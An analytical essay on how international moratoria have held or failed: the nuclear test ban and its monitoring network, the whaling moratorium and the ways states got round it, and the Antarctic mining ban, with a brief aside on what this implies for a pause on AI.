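| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Sound waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, 40 of which can also measure noble gases, and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because sound travels so far in water. Local institutions run the stations under contract, so a host government might try to falsify the data. To prevent this, each station digitally signs its data, and the equipment enclosures have devices that reveal tampering.

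The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The Geneva experts of 1958 aimed for a threshold ten times as high with a similar number of land stations, so most of the improvement came from better instruments and computing. States can also add data from their own sensors and from civilian seismic networks.

### North Korea's six tests

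North Korea first tested on 9 October 2006, when the treaty's monitoring network was about 60 percent complete. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that more than twenty seismic stations, one of them in South America, recorded the explosion. Signatory states received an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude in less than two hours, and a detailed analysis two days later. The data narrowed the location to well under 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that the treaty would allow inspectors to search.

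The tremor looked like an explosion, but a large chemical explosion could have caused a similar one. Only radioactive material could prove that it was nuclear. Even a well-sealed underground test may leak noble gases such as xenon-133, which barely react with rock and can seep up through it. Two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, measured raised levels of xenon-133. Analysts ran weather models backwards from Yellowknife and found that the gas could have come from the North Korean site.

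The next test, in May 2009, showed that a larger network does not guarantee proof that an explosion was nuclear. The number of stations that recorded the tremor rose from 22 to 61, but none found radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* includes one estimate that the site had contained more than 99.9 percent of it. The report could not rule out a chemical explosion staged to look like a nuclear test, but most people accepted North Korea's claim that the test was nuclear.

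In February 2013, more than 90 stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, and governments received the data before North Korea announced the test. The station at Takasaki, Japan, detected radioactive xenon almost two months later. North Korea tested twice more in 2016. Its sixth and largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, but the CTBTO still maintained in *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* that only airborne radioactivity could confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

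This record is good evidence that the network detects an undisguised test of around a kiloton or more within hours. It is weaker evidence that the network would detect a concealed test, because North Korea announced every test and used a site that other countries were already watching. Detection also did not stop North Korea, which held five more tests after the UN Security Council condemned the first.

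### Why most states have kept to it

States have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 explosions in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan account for four of the ten, all in May 1998, and North Korea for the other six.

The established nuclear powers found substitutes for testing. The United States replaced tests with supercomputer simulations, X-ray images of imploding mock weapons and experiments on small amounts of plutonium. Rusten notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need to resume testing. Russia relies on similar methods.

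The simulations depend on data from old tests, which gives the states that tested most a reason to keep others from resuming. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45. Losey (2025) reported in *Defense News* that specialists agreed new American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. Rusten thinks China would gain most from a general resumption of testing but is very unlikely to go first.

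France met political opposition when it broke its pause in testing. In June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific, partly to gather data for a simulation programme. Rioters burned part of the airport in Tahiti, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its 1973 case, but the Court refused because that case had concerned atmospheric tests. France stopped after six tests, the last of them in January 1996. It signed the CTBT that September, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site.

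The protests probably shortened the series but did not prevent it, and France had always presented these tests as its last, so the episode is only moderate evidence that outrage keeps governments from testing. The political consequences of testing may well be more serious now. In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the former diplomat Simon Cleobury argues that a moratorium grows more valuable the longer states observe it, because breaking it then means breaking a norm.

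Resuming tests could also damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the five nuclear powers promised a test ban in 1995 as part of the deal in which other states agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely.

Finally, each government expects that its own test would set off others. After India's tests in 1998, the 1992 American law no longer prevented a US test, but the United States still did not conduct one. The threat of tests in response deters a first test only while governments believe that nobody has already tested in secret. It also gives them a reason to stay ready to test. The United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes that would let them resume testing, and in 2023 satellite images showed new tunnels, roads or storage buildings at all three countries' test sites.

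### Tests too small to define or detect

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Early in the negotiations the nuclear powers wanted to allow very small ones, until France and the United States dropped the idea in August 1995. Since then the five powers have said that the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, meaning one in which each round of atom splitting sets off at least as much in the next. This "zero-yield" standard permits subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium but the chain reaction dies out.

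The physical difference between a subcritical experiment and a forbidden test that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT is clear, but outsiders can't see it. Both can take place in the same tunnel with much the same equipment, and a distant seismometer couldn't identify either one from its tremor. The United States has accused Russia of holding very low-yield tests. Russia has questioned chemical explosions that the United States set off in Nevada in 2023 and 2024, which American officials described as research on detecting such tests.

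Neutron detectors placed next to an experiment could show whether it had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. In June 2023 the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, publicly proposed an approach of this kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), campaigners had already suggested checks at test sites in 2005, but some states dismissed them as premature.

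### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025, shortly after Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests, and that some people read the post as referring to missiles. Within days, the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

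President Putin nevertheless ordered his military to prepare options for testing, while his spokesman repeated that Russia would not be the first to test. China reaffirmed its moratorium. That autumn, the UN General Assembly passed its yearly resolution supporting the CTBT by 168 votes to 1. The United States cast the only vote against, its first ever, and said it was "not currently pursuing" ratification.

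On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in underground cavities, a method that had worried American negotiators in 1959. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "outright lies".

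The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and these data alone were not enough to identify their cause with confidence. Arise News reported that Yeaw considered the signal a single explosion, inconsistent with mining or an earthquake.

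A rough calculation shows why the data cannot settle the matter. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the relation

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT packed tightly in rock. In 1966 the United States fired a small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. With the same muffling, a test of almost 400 tons would also register at 2.75. The American charge is therefore physically plausible, and so is an ordinary blast of a few tons. The relation comes from much larger explosions, so these figures are only indicative.

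Other evidence has done little to settle whether China conducted the test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the American think tank CSIS, found nothing in the images to support or disprove the claim. The US government may have secret intelligence that strengthens its case, but other countries can't assess it without seeing it.

The United States has stood by the accusation. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests. In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. As of early December 2026, no country had openly conducted a nuclear test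 since North Korea in 2017.

### What the unratified treaty adds

The Soviet, French and American pauses in testing began before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, so the treaty alone does not explain nearly thirty years of restraint. The powers that stopped had large stores of test data, and the states that most wanted to test, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, did so.

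The best evidence that the norm against testing has some force of its own comes from India and Pakistan, which have not tested since 1998 even though neither signed the test-ban treaty. India has had a reason to test again, since some of its own scientists say the hydrogen bomb it tested that year failed. Fear of sanctions and of losing nuclear trade explains part of this restraint, but those penalties exist largely because other governments now consider testing unacceptable, a view the treaty helped to create. The 2025 episode also suggests that the norm has force, since an American president appeared to order tests and within days his own energy secretary ruled out explosions.

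The treaty's more tangible contribution is its monitoring network, which governments pay for and use even though the ban is not in force. In 1961 American officials could only guess whether the Soviet Union was cheating, but today the public would learn of an unconcealed test of any useful size the same day.

Without ratification, the treaty's on-site inspections are unavailable. If the treaty were in force, a member could request an inspection, which the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Approval takes 30 of the council's 51 votes, so a well-connected state might still block a visit. In October and November 2026, about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert with 150 tonnes of equipment. Russians took part, as CTBTO head Robert Floyd confirmed in an interview with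 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

Ratification now would do little to resolve the dispute over June 2020. Xenon-133, the gas an inspector would look for first, has a half-life of about five days, so any from that month disappeared within months. Drilling might still find longer-lived debris, but only if China let a team in and the team knew where to drill.

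## The moratorium on commercial whaling

Commercial whaling is a harder case than nuclear testing because several countries still had ships, crews and customers, and their governments openly wanted whaling to continue.

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including 874,000 fin whales and 762,000 sperm whales, according to Humane Society International, a campaign group. At the peak they killed about 70,000 a year. Explosive harpoons and steam-powered boats made even the fastest species easy to catch, and factory ships, which processed carcasses at sea, let fleets spend a whole season in the Antarctic. The fleets hunted the largest species first. When blue whales became scarce, they turned to fin whales, then to the smaller sei and minke whales.

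### The 1946 convention and the 1982 vote

Fifteen whaling nations adopted the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, hoping to conserve whales so that the industry could continue. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and lists catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. Under Article III, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1946 Whaling Convention*, each member has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions. Changing the Schedule requires three-quarters of the members who vote for or against. The limits are supposed to be based on scientific findings and to consider the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

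For decades the limits did little to protect whales. The IWC counted its Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could fill its quota with whichever species it met, including the rarest. The commission dropped the unit only in 1972. Through the 1960s it also ignored its Scientific Committee's advice and set limits higher than the stocks could sustain.

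In 1972 a UN conference on the environment called for a ten-year moratorium. The IWC, which then had 14 members, declined, preferring to set limits for each species and stock. Over the next decade states opposed to whaling joined, and by 1982 the IWC had 37 members. That year they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The motion needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, and it would have failed if two of the abstaining states had opposed it.

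The moratorium, set out in the new paragraph 10(e) in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, applied from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The commission promised to keep it under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. Supporters cited the danger of extinction, the poor population data and the cruelty of the hunt.

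By 1982 the most depleted species already had some protection. A timeline by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, lists a 1966 ban on hunting blue and humpback whales, a 1976 ban on hunting fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere, and a 1979 ban on factory-ship whaling of all species except minkes.

### The ways around it

The convention left several legal ways to continue killing whales. The totals below sum the International Whaling Commission's yearly catch records, which include whales that hunters struck and lost.

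| Route | How it works | Main users and whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | A member that objects within 90 days is not bound | Norway, 16,127 (1986–2022); Soviet Union, 6,056 and Japan, 5,519 (both 1985–87) |
| Reservation | A state rejoins the IWC but rejects paragraph 10(e) | Iceland, 1,454 (2006–22) |
| Research permit | A government licenses its own whalers to kill for science | Japan, 17,637 (1987–2019) |
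| Aboriginal subsistence | The IWC sets separate limits for named communities | Greenland, Alaska, Chukotka and St Vincent, 365 in 2022 |
| Leaving | A non-member sets its own limits | Japan, 1,136 (2019–22) |

Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982, paused its commercial hunt after the 1987 season and resumed it in 1993. It hunts only minke whales, and its biggest catch since then was 736 in 2014. The IWC asked Norway to stop in 1995, 1996 and 1997, but Norway raised its quota instead. In 1992 it had founded a rival body with Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which gave the North Atlantic whalers an alternative forum if the IWC collapsed.

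In 1982 Iceland missed the 90-day deadline for objecting to the moratorium. It killed 362 whales under research permits, left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, which in effect gave it a second chance to object. In the reservation, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Iceland promised no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while talks on new management rules were making progress. Sweden and other members objected that a state could not rejoin on such terms. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and had killed 1,000 fin whales and 454 minkes by the end of 2022.

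Subsistence hunting has caused the least trouble. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets the limits, and the hunters have to use the meat locally. For example, the IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* allowed native hunters in Alaska and Chukotka to land 392 bowhead whales between 2019 and 2025. Japan long complained of a double standard, because the commission repeatedly refused a similar quota for Japanese coastal towns with their own whaling traditions.

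### Japan's research whaling

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in the 1980s under American pressure. In the 1987/88 season, the first after its commercial fleet left the Antarctic, it sent ships back with permits to kill minke whales for research, and they killed 273. Article VIII of the convention lets each government decide how many whales its scientists may kill. It also requires the carcasses to be processed, which made it legal to sell the meat.

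Japan expanded its Antarctic programme in 2005, planning to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. The Court asked whether the programme's design was reasonable given its stated aims, without trying to decide what counts as good science. On 31 March 2014 it found, by twelve votes to four, that the design was not reasonable. Japan had barely considered non-lethal methods and could not properly explain its sample sizes. It had also left its plans unchanged although catches were far below target, with 103 minkes in 2012/13 and no humpbacks in any year. The programme had killed about 3,600 minkes and produced two peer-reviewed papers that the Court considered relevant.

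Japan obeyed the order to revoke the permits and caught nothing in the Antarctic in 2014/15. The next season it started a new programme with a smaller target and killed 335 minke whales, so the judgment reduced Antarctic whaling but did not end it. In October 2015 Japan also told the UN that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life, which meant the same legal challenge could not be repeated.

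In September 2018 Japan asked the IWC to allow commercial whaling of abundant stocks and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Although the moratorium no longer bound it, Japan's catch fell from 640 whales in 2018, including the Antarctic season that began that year, to 307 in 2020. *In Graphic Detail* (Larry Pynn, 2024) reports fewer than 300 kills in 2023, but also that Japan had put fin whales back on its list of species to hunt and built a new whaling ship.

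### What monitoring found

The worst cheating happened before the moratorium. In 1948, Soviet fleets began sending the IWC false catch reports while their industry secretly kept accurate ones. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the Soviet Union caught 534,204 whales in total and left 178,811 of them out of its reports. Most of the unreported whales were caught in the Antarctic, where the Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales but killed at least 338,336, according to *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). It reported 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere but killed nearly 18 times as many, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*.

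The Soviet Union's falsification of its catch reports was proved only in the early 1990s, after the country collapsed and Russian biologists released the original records. Until 1972 no independent inspector checked any catch report, so the IWC's scientists were estimating populations from figures that one of the two largest whaling fleets had made up.

In 1972 the IWC began placing international observers on factory ships. Soviet fleets still killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year, as Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* recounts. The catcher boats radioed ahead, and once the observer was out of the way, the crew could cut a carcass beyond recognition in only about half an hour. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, add that some observers colluded and that one person could not watch the deck around the clock.

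The observers nevertheless greatly changed Japanese reporting. Sperm whales had a minimum legal length of 11.6 metres, which few females reach. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reports for the Southern Hemisphere with the secret records of one Soviet fleet that hunted in the same waters. Between 1960 and 1971 the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 2.8 percent were of legal length. Japan reported 5,799 females and claimed that 98 percent were of legal length, and that nearly nine in ten measured between 11.6 and 12 metres. Once observers came aboard, the share reported as legal dropped to 9 percent. The most plausible explanation is that Japanese crews had been overstating the lengths of undersized whales. The IWC had said in 1965 that it had "massive evidence" of large-scale breaches of the size rule, but it did nothing.

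DNA tests let outsiders check compliance without boarding a ship. From 1993 researchers bought whale meat in Japanese shops, sequenced its DNA and found protected species. In 2009 investigators did the same at a restaurant in Los Angeles and another in Seoul. Baker, Steel and colleagues reported the results in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* (2010). They identified sei whale in Los Angeles. Thirteen products from the Seoul restaurant came from one species of dolphin and four species of whale, including Antarctic minke, which does not live near Korea. The DNA profile of a piece of fin whale from Seoul matched meat bought in Japan in 2007, and the probability of a chance match was about 7 in 100 billion. American prosecutors charged the Los Angeles restaurant and its chef.

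Researchers can also use market surveys to estimate how many whales are sold. The more often they buy meat from the same whale, the fewer whales the market probably contains. In 2007 Baker and other colleagues used this method to estimate that about 827 minke whales had passed through South Korean markets between 1999 and 2003. The official figure for whales caught accidentally in fishing nets in that period was 458.

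A DNA profile can show whether a whale was killed legally only if it can be checked against a register of every whale in the legal catch. Japan and Norway keep such registers, but as of 2010 neither would hand its register to an independent body, and both opposed market surveys as a way to monitor whaling.

Activist ships did more to obstruct whaling than to uncover new information about it. The protest group Sea Shepherd chased Japan's Antarctic fleet almost every season from the mid-2000s, and its footage showed the public kills that Japan was already reporting. Japan took 680 minke whales in 2008/09 but only 171 in 2010/11, when it called the fleet home early and blamed the protesters. Sea Shepherd stopped chasing the fleet in 2017, saying that Japan was now tracking the group's ships by military satellite.

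Since 1988, governments have declared most of the whales their fleets killed, and they dispute whether the killing was allowed. Smaller illegal catches have continued, and the Korean surveys suggest that these are easiest to hide among accidental catches.

### How much the moratorium achieved

| Year | Whales killed, all types of hunt |
|---|---|
| Peak years | about 70,000 |
| 1986 | 6,718 |
| 1988 | 658 |
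| 2005 | 2,319 |
| 2023 | 1,213 |

The figures for 1986 and 2023 come from Statista, a data company that uses IWC records. Those for 1988 and 2005 are sums from the IWC's own lists, with each Antarctic season counted in the year it began.

About nine-tenths of the fall in whale catches from their peak had happened by 1986, when Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union were still hunting commercially under their objections to the moratorium. A few smaller whaling countries had stopped because of the vote, which accounts for some of that fall. Most of it happened because the fleets had run out of large whales, the IWC had already protected several species, and cheaper products had replaced whale oil.

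The moratorium matters most for the drop in the catch from 6,718 whales to 658 in two years, but it did not cause that drop alone. Two US laws backed the IWC's vote with the threat of trade penalties. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allows the president to ban fish imports from a country that undermines a conservation agreement. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 requires the government to cut such a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half. Such threats had worked before, as when Chile, Peru and South Korea joined the IWC after Washington threatened them in 1978.

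The fish that Japanese boats caught off Alaska were worth many times as much as Japan's whaling. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection if the United States did not invoke the two laws. American environmental groups sued to force the sanctions, and the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in 1986. The United States cut the Soviet Union's fishing quota in 1985, and the Soviet fleet stopped commercial whaling two years later.

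This leverage faded as American boats took over the Alaskan fishery, leaving little foreign quota to withhold by about 1988. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the US government formally declared that Norway was undermining the IWC, but President Clinton imposed no sanctions. Norwegian officials expected consumer boycotts to have little effect, and the hunt grew from 157 whales in 1993 to 625 in 1998.

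Since then, falling demand has probably limited catches more than diplomacy has. People in Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and now eat a few thousand. In a survey quoted by the Earth Island Institute, an American environmental group, only 7 percent of 1,000 Japanese consumers had recently bought any. Norway's whalers regularly catch fewer whales than their government allows. In 2018 they killed 454 minke whales out of a quota of 1,278.

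Whale populations have recovered unevenly. About 50,000 humpbacks now migrate to Antarctic feeding grounds, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Fin whales are returning too, and an opinion article in Common Dreams cites about 50,000 in one part of the Antarctic and about 40,000 in part of the central North Atlantic. Antarctic blue whales remain very rare. North Atlantic right whales number only a few hundred despite some ninety years of protection, because ships and fishing gear still kill them.

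The moratorium mainly spared the species that whalers were still hunting, above all minkes. Humpbacks and blue whales had been off limits for about twenty years by 1986, and the worst remaining threat to them, the Soviet poaching fleet, had stopped by about 1980. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency therefore went too far when she told Mongabay (2026) that the ban "literally saved the great whales from extinction". The moratorium also removed the legal market that might have tempted fleets back as the larger whales recovered. That second effect could be the more valuable one, though nobody can measure how much whaling it prevented.

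### The review of 1990

The Scientific Committee reported on time that whalers could safely hunt some stocks. Estimates from that period put the minke population at about 761,000 in the Antarctic and 87,000 in the north-east Atlantic. IWC members that opposed whaling replied that the commission first needed a reliable method for setting catch limits, and the committee spent the next few years developing one.

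The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee compared several rival formulas for setting catch quotas by simulating a century of whaling under each, using deliberately faulty data. The chosen formula needs only past catches and population surveys, sets smaller quotas when the surveys are uncertain, and allows no hunting from a stock below 54 percent of its original size. Its developers had been sceptical of whaling, which their Japanese rivals found ironic.

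In 1993 the commission still declined to adopt the formula. The committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, calling it unacceptable for a body that manages whaling "not to have a workable procedure on its books". The IWC accepted the formula in principle in 1994 but would not use it until members agreed on inspections, observers and who would pay for them. Those talks lasted until 2006 and failed. The biologist Sidney Holt, a leading opponent of whaling, wrote on the campaign site Ocean Sentry that the procedure went unused for "essentially political reasons".

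The moratorium survived a failed review because of the voting rule. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, notes that paragraph 10(e) called for reassessment but not for a new vote of approval. Lifting the moratorium takes the same three-quarters majority as adopting it did, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes can keep it in place indefinitely. Had the limits expired in 1990 unless three-quarters of the members renewed them, slightly more than a quarter could have ended the moratorium. An AI pause that only promises a review would leave open whether the pause continues or ends when members cannot agree, and the answer would probably decide how long it lasted.

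Both sides recruited members to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to gain votes. Opponents of whaling had done so before 1982, and Japan later won the support of small states that received its aid. In 1994 the IWC's vice-chairman reportedly told environmental groups that Japan's vote buying was "transparent" but that he had no documents to prove it. Japan denied buying votes. Some campaigners, meanwhile, were threatening Caribbean states with tourist boycotts. In 2006 the whaling side won a vote 33 to 32 on a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". Lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

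In 2010 the IWC considered a compromise in which anti-whaling states would approve commercial hunting by Japan, Norway and Iceland for ten years. In return, the three countries would accept much smaller catches and outside inspection, with DNA registers and market surveys. The talks collapsed that June.

The most recent attempt came at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Australia, which ended on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. The voting rule also hindered opponents of whaling, whose proposed sanctuary in the South Atlantic again fell short of the majority it needed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in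 Hobart* (2026). The commission now has 89 members, so if all of them vote, 23 can block any change to the Schedule.

### Was it fair to keep it?

Whaling governments say their opponents broke a bargain. They joined the IWC under a treaty that provides for developing the industry and basing catch limits on science. They argue that the IWC promised in 1982 to review the moratorium on scientific advice, but that once the scientists had done the work, the majority found new reasons to refuse to allow whaling. Japan's commissioner, Kazuo Shima, complained in 1993 that "we should not permit religious arguments in this field". Canada left the IWC straight after the 1982 vote on similar grounds, although it had stopped commercial whaling ten years earlier. On this view, members that wanted a permanent ban should have said so in 1982 and tried to change the treaty.

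Defenders of the moratorium answer that the commission promised only to consider new limits, and that the treaty leaves the decision to a three-quarters vote. History also supports their position on inspection, because a formula that relies on past catches needs accurate catch reports, and two of the largest whaling nations had falsified theirs. Some defenders argue that members may change their minds about whether killing whales for profit is acceptable at all. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in 2014 when it described the convention as an evolving instrument.

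The moratorium's defenders are right about the law, and their demand for inspection was reasonable after the Soviet revelations. But many of them would have voted against commercial whaling under any inspection scheme, and the talks gave the whaling states good reason to think so. As a result, the IWC never gained control of the hunting that continued. Norway and Japan now set their own commercial limits, and so does Iceland whenever it hunts. A government considering a "provisional" halt to something it values could reasonably ask whether the other parties would honor the review clause.

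## The ban on mining in Antarctica

In 1991, the states that govern Antarctica prohibited mining and oil drilling there. Nobody has ever run a commercial mine or oil well in Antarctica, so these states gave up something they might have wanted later, whereas the whaling commission tried to restrain an industry that already had ships and customers.

### Freezing the claims

By the 1940s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* lists them as Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but both kept a basis for claiming territory later.

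In 1948 the United States proposed that the United Nations or a joint commission should run Antarctica, but only two other states supported the idea. Chile suggested freezing all claims and objections for five to ten years, so that states could do research without every new hut counting as a move in a territorial dispute. According to Herzog and Parson, Chile's idea stalled, then revived when twelve states planned the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of 1957 and 1958. Those states made a gentlemen's agreement that nothing they did during the programme would change anyone's legal position. It worked, and the same twelve wrote a more careful version into the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

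Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, claimants keep their claims and other states may keep rejecting them. While the treaty is in force, no state can make a new claim, enlarge an old one or use new activity to support one. Chile had imagined a freeze of ten years at most, but it has lasted more than sixty, probably because no government had to concede anything to accept it.

The freeze on territorial claims also makes mining harder, because a company that wants to drill needs a licence from somebody with a secure right to grant one, and nobody has that right in Antarctica.

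### The convention that failed

The negotiators of 1959 left minerals out of the treaty because they thought the subject controversial and premature. In the 1970s companies became interested because of new discoveries and better technology, but they were reluctant to invest without legal rules. In 1976 the treaty states agreed to negotiate those rules and to refrain voluntarily from exploration and mining in the meantime.

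In June 1988 the parties unanimously adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It would have allowed a mining project only after a rigorous environmental assessment and a consensus among the parties that the project would do no significant harm, and it would have banned mining in some protected areas.

Environmental groups campaigned against the convention and wanted Antarctica to be a "world park" without mining. In 1989 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the idea. More importantly, the Australian and French governments, led by Bob Hawke and Michel Rocard, announced that they would not ratify the convention. Their decision shocked the other treaty members, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016). The convention could not take effect unless every claimant state joined, so either refusal alone would have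 stopped it.

A similar rule has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit nuclear tests, out of force. In Antarctica, the rule held up an agreement that would have permitted mining. States were already refraining from mining, so the restraint stayed in place when the talks failed. A pause adopted during negotiations can therefore outlast them if no state is eager enough to break it.

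Support for regulated mining then fell quickly. The US Congress barred American firms from Antarctic mining in 1990, although the Bush administration still wanted to keep mining as an option. By April 1991, the Australian government was convinced that Britain, which had backed the convention, would accept a permanent ban (MercoPress, 2021).

When the treaty states met in Madrid in June 1991 to sign a mining ban, 25 voting members were ready and only the United States was not. The chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said "we simply needed more time" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*). A British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted to reconsider how the ban could be amended (Hansard, 1991). On 3 July, President Bush announced that the United States would sign. A committee of the House of Representatives later explained that the government had accepted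 an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case the country needed Antarctic minerals one day. The government had therefore "insisted upon the withdrawal clause" as a condition of signing (quoted in Daily Maverick, *Antarctica’s mining ban may face meltdown, but let’s pretend everything’s chill*, 2023).

### What the Madrid Protocol prohibits

The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol, dates from 4 October 1991. Article 7 reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The Protocol does not define scientific research (Centre for International Law, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). It forbids reservations, so no state could join with an opt-out like the one Iceland used to get around the whaling moratorium.

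The Protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 Consultative Parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic affairs, had ratified it. Today 29 of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties are Consultative Parties.

Article 25 governs any change to the ban.

| Step | When | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by unanimity | At any time | Agreement of all Consultative Parties |
| Review conference | From 14 January 2048 | A request by one Consultative Party |
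| Adoption of an amendment at the conference | From 2048 | A majority of all parties, including 20 of the original 26 voting states |
| Entry into force of that amendment | After adoption | Ratification by three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all of the original 26 |
| Withdrawal from the Protocol | If an adopted amendment is still not in force after three years | Notice by any party, effective two years later |

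Adopting an amendment at the conference requires the support of 20 of the 26 original voting states, which is three-quarters rounded up. Seven of them could therefore block it, and the seven claimant states would be enough on their own. Ratification is harder still, because each of the 26 has a veto.

A further condition, which applies only to mining, keeps the prohibition in place until a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide which activities are acceptable. Before it could delete Article 7, a conference would therefore have to write something like the convention that failed in 1989, on terms that all 26 states would ratify.

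The last row of the table is the American clause. Suppose that in 2048 a conference adopts rules for mining and France refuses to ratify them. From 2051 any party could give notice, and from 2053 it could leave the Protocol. France would have to choose between regulated mining and the chance that some states would mine under only the rules of the 1959 treaty. The clause weakens the veto and gives states that want mining more bargaining power.

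The exit from the Antarctic mining ban is far more restrictive than the three-month exit in the 1963 test ban treaty. Herzog and Parson make it look easier than it is. They write that a state could escape by proposing a mining regime that the others fail to bring into force, but under Article 25 the three-year wait before a state can give notice of withdrawal starts only after a conference has adopted the amendment. A state that wanted to leave would first need at least 20 of the original voting states to support a mining regime.

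### The ban does not expire in 2048

The ban does not expire or come up for renewal in 2048, although many people believe it does. It stays in place even if a conference meets and fails to agree. S&P Global's *Russia stokes political tensions with hunt for Antarctic oil* (2020), an otherwise careful report for the oil industry, describes the ban as coming up for "possible renewal" that year. Herzog and Parson and some other scholars still call it a "fifty-year moratorium", which gives the same impression.

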